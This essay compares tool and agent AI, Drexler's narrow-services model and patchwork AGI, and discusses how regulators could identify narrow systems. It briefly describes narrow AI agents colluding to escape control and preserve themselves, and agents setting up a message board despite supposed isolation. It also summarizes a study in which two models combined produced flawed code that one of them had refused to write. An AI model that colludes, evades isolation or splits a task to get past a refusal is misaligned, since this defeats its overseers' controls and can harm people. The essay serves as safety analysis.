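Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

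Gwern also argues that being able to act helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which outside software to use. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This comparison covers only performance, and an operator also has to consider the harm an agent could do by acting. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train.

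Both game programs are narrow, and a Go program that plays itself doesn't learn psychology, so these examples support a prediction about autonomy more than one about generality. But Gwern also quotes Bostrom's argument about generality. The economy contains too many tasks for programmers to write special software for each one, and some tasks would change before the software was finished. A system that learns new tasks by itself would therefore have a large advantage. Letting a system choose its own data and software also loosens the limits on its knowledge and permissions.

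A tool can become an agent without anyone deciding that it should. Karnofsky gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. Gwern replies that drivers change the traffic by following its routes and that the company's tests on users probably favour whatever increases use, so the whole system behaves like an agent with a hidden goal. *Tools want to become agents* also argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan with the resources available, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may give it a larger role. A tool with no information about itself couldn't propose such a plan, which is a reason to prefer one trained only on proteins.

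Events since 2016 mostly support Gwern on autonomy. In 2019 a researcher described how YouTube had replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. The researcher called the change the largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". Within weeks of OpenAI opening access to GPT-3 in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it act alone. Aguirre notes that companies called 2025 the "year of the agent", and Bengio and colleagues describe the leading companies as focused on agents that can do almost any human task. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the same reasons as Gwern: agents make business sense, and users want them.

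The prediction about learning has been less accurate, or is at least harder to judge. Much of what current language models can do comes from predicting a fixed collection of text, which looks more like training a tool than an agent. Gwern counts this as learning from agents, because people's actions produced the text. Gwern also allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, so the argument doesn't rule out a law that keeps people involved. Such a law would have to hold against the growing commercial advantage of leaving them out.

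### AI as a collection of services

Drexler reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that people want services, such as a translation or an engine design, and that a single agent able to do everything would add little if a full range of these services were available.

He begins with one bounded service, a translation system that receives a text, returns it in another language, and is then finished. Knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology would improve its translations. But if developers train the system for both quality and efficiency, it should spend its computation on translating and none on planning for the future.

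Developing a translation system is a separate service from translating, and it is also bounded. It uses far more data and computation than any single translation. The finished system doesn't have to keep learning, so its developers can test it at length before they release it. To improve it, they can collect experience from all the copies in use and train a replacement.

Drexler applies this to AI research. As developers automate more of the work of designing and training systems, AI improves faster, and those improvements help automate more of the work. This self-improvement is spread across many programs and research groups, and no single system rewrites its own code. When development services can produce almost any new service that people ask for, the collection as a whole is generally intelligent, though no single system in it needs to be.

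The director of the enzyme laboratory might ask for a program that schedules experiments. A development service would train one on the laboratory's records, staff would test it, and the laboratory would then use it with its settings fixed. If she later wanted a program to manage purchases, she would ask for a separate one instead of having the scheduler trained to handle money.

These services have narrow tasks but sometimes broad knowledge. Drexler's ideal translator would know a great deal about psychology, so it would have the understanding of people and the command of language needed to manipulate them. Its safety depends on it having no reason to do so. An operator who doubts that this makes it safe would also restrict what the translator knows, which would make its translations worse.

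Drexler also argues that people gain less by handing AI systems strategic decisions than tactical ones. On battlefields and in financial markets, people may give up tactical control to get faster reactions, despite the risks. Strategic decisions allow more time and carry higher stakes, and people can evaluate the advice before they act on it. This argument is plausible for the choice of which plastic to target, but less convincing where many small tactical decisions add up to a strategy that nobody chose.

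So far, companies have moved away from his picture in one respect. They mostly sell one general model for translation, programming and advice, because a single model is easier to build and maintain than hundreds. If Nvidia's argument for small models is right, cost could push routine work back towards specialised ones.

### When narrow systems add up to a general one

Carlsmith objected that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can act as a fairly general agent. In his example, such systems do the work of a company's chief executive. One generates plans, another predicts each plan's effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would judge the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. None of them alone has the goal of raising earnings, but together they plan for that goal much as an executive would.

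People would build this arrangement on purpose, so its generality wouldn't surprise them. They could also do some of the steps themselves, such as by using an actual panel instead of the system that predicts ethical approval. Carlsmith expects pressure to automate those steps too, for the same reason that a faster enzyme system makes the director's review seem slow.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. The paper describes four agents that produce a financial report. The first divides up the work, the second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts figures from the filings, and the fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then assembles the report, which none of the four could have produced alone.

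In this account, specialised agents still have a role because a leading model costs more than most tasks are worth. Shared communication standards make agents cheaper to connect. If connecting them stays expensive, a patchwork of agents will form slowly, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that a better program for assigning tasks could make an existing network much more capable quite suddenly. The network might not need a central coordinator, since agents could find and hire one another.

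This is a hypothesis about future networks, which the financial report example illustrates but does not test. The coordinating agent in the example also does very general work, since it has to interpret the request, determine what a good report contains and detect when a part is missing. If that agent is a broad language model, the network has not produced generality from narrow parts alone, because one of its parts was already general.

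Suppose instead that one program ranks enzymes, another orders the DNA and a third reads the measurements, always in that order. This fixed sequence covers more of the laboratory's work than any one program, but it can't switch to a different task. Whether a combination of narrow systems regains the generality its parts lack therefore depends largely on what connects the parts and how freely it can rearrange them.

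If 20 services can pass work to one another in any order, there are 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five steps. If each service can send its output to only two approved services, there are 20 × 2^4, or 320. A team could test 320 sequences, but not 3.2 million. An operator can therefore keep a collection of narrow systems fairly predictable by restricting the connections between them, but this also prevents useful combinations that nobody planned.

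Testing AI models separately isn't enough to show what they can do in combination. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tried to get working code with a deliberate security flaw. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused to write it, and Meta's weaker Llama 2 70B attempted it but usually failed. The researchers then asked Opus only for secure code, a harmless request, and had Llama edit the flaw into it. This succeeded in 43 per cent of cases, while neither model alone succeeded in much more than 3 per cent.

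A language model graded the results. Some combinations made less of a difference. The small model Mistral 7B succeeded 24 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent with help from Opus. All of these were general models, and people planned how to divide the work, so the experiment is good evidence that an operator with bad aims can combine safe parts, but only indirect evidence about narrow systems. Still, the same division of labour would work with a protein predictor that judges toxicity and a language model that explains how to order materials.

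Narrow systems might also combine against their operator. Bengio and colleagues hold that a narrow AI with no expertise in persuasion or hacking can't escape by itself, even if it is superhuman in its own domain. But if several narrow agents each try to preserve themselves, one might supply the hacking and another the persuasion. Nobody would have to program them to collude if cooperating at people's expense made it easier for each to reach its goals.

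Two AI systems need more than complementary skills to cooperate on their own initiative. Each needs a goal that extends beyond its task, a way to communicate with the other, and enough understanding to recognize how the other could help. A protein predictor and a chess engine have none of these, no matter how many run side by side. Copies of one model are a more serious concern because they may share goals and have little to negotiate.

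Drexler considers collusion fragile and easy to disrupt, even among very advanced systems. An operator could, for example, use systems with different training, limit what they can send one another and erase their memories between tasks. Limits on communication can fail, however. In July, OpenAI's agents set up a message board even though they were supposed to be isolated. Those were general agents, many of them copies of one model, so the incident is weak evidence about whether narrow systems would do the same.

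People can become parts of a patchwork too. Tomašev and colleagues describe networks of agents that set their own objectives and hire people for physical work or specialised tasks the agents can't do. Someone who delivers a sealed package for such a network provides an ability it lacks, but he isn't its operator and may not know what the package is for.

### Whether a regulator could recognise a narrow system

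Laws that treat narrow systems more leniently need a way to identify them. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition sets no minimum number of tasks, and any count would depend on how tasks are divided. For example, translating between 50 languages could count as one task, or as thousands if each language pair and direction is counted separately.

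In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication, and a model that just transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training exceeded the threshold.

Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to breadth. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter per token. A language model with one billion parameters and ten trillion tokens of training text would then take 6 × 10^22 operations and fall below the threshold, although it can write about almost any subject. A protein model with 100 billion parameters and one trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^23 and exceed the threshold, though the condition about generating language would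 still exclude it.

Aguirre proposes regulating AI systems in tiers, based on how many of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) they are strong in. Specialised or weaker systems would face lighter oversight, while the most dangerous would need strong guarantees of safety before anyone built them. A regulator would still have to decide where strong generality begins, and developers would have a reason to argue that their systems fall just short of it.

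Treaty proposals have the same problem when they make exceptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The body that administers it could allow exceptions in fields it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Naming a field is simpler than measuring generality, but systems in the same field can work very differently. A medical system could be a program that reads mammograms or a broad language model that talks to patients.

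A regulator could learn more from how a developer made a system than from the system's answers. If inspectors could confirm from the records that the training data contained only protein sequences and measurements, they would have good reason to believe that the system knows no English. A cut-down general model would be much harder to certify, because an ability can remain in the model after it stops appearing in the answers, as Korean did in one unlearning experiment. Inspectors would have to try to bring the ability back by retraining the model, and a failed attempt wouldn't prove that a better one would fail.

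Certifying models one at a time also misses what they do together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether a stable group of agents starts to exchange unusually large amounts of information. Nobody has established what level of any of these would indicate a general system. A regulator would also need access to traffic between agents that belong to different companies, which may not know what each other's systems are doing.
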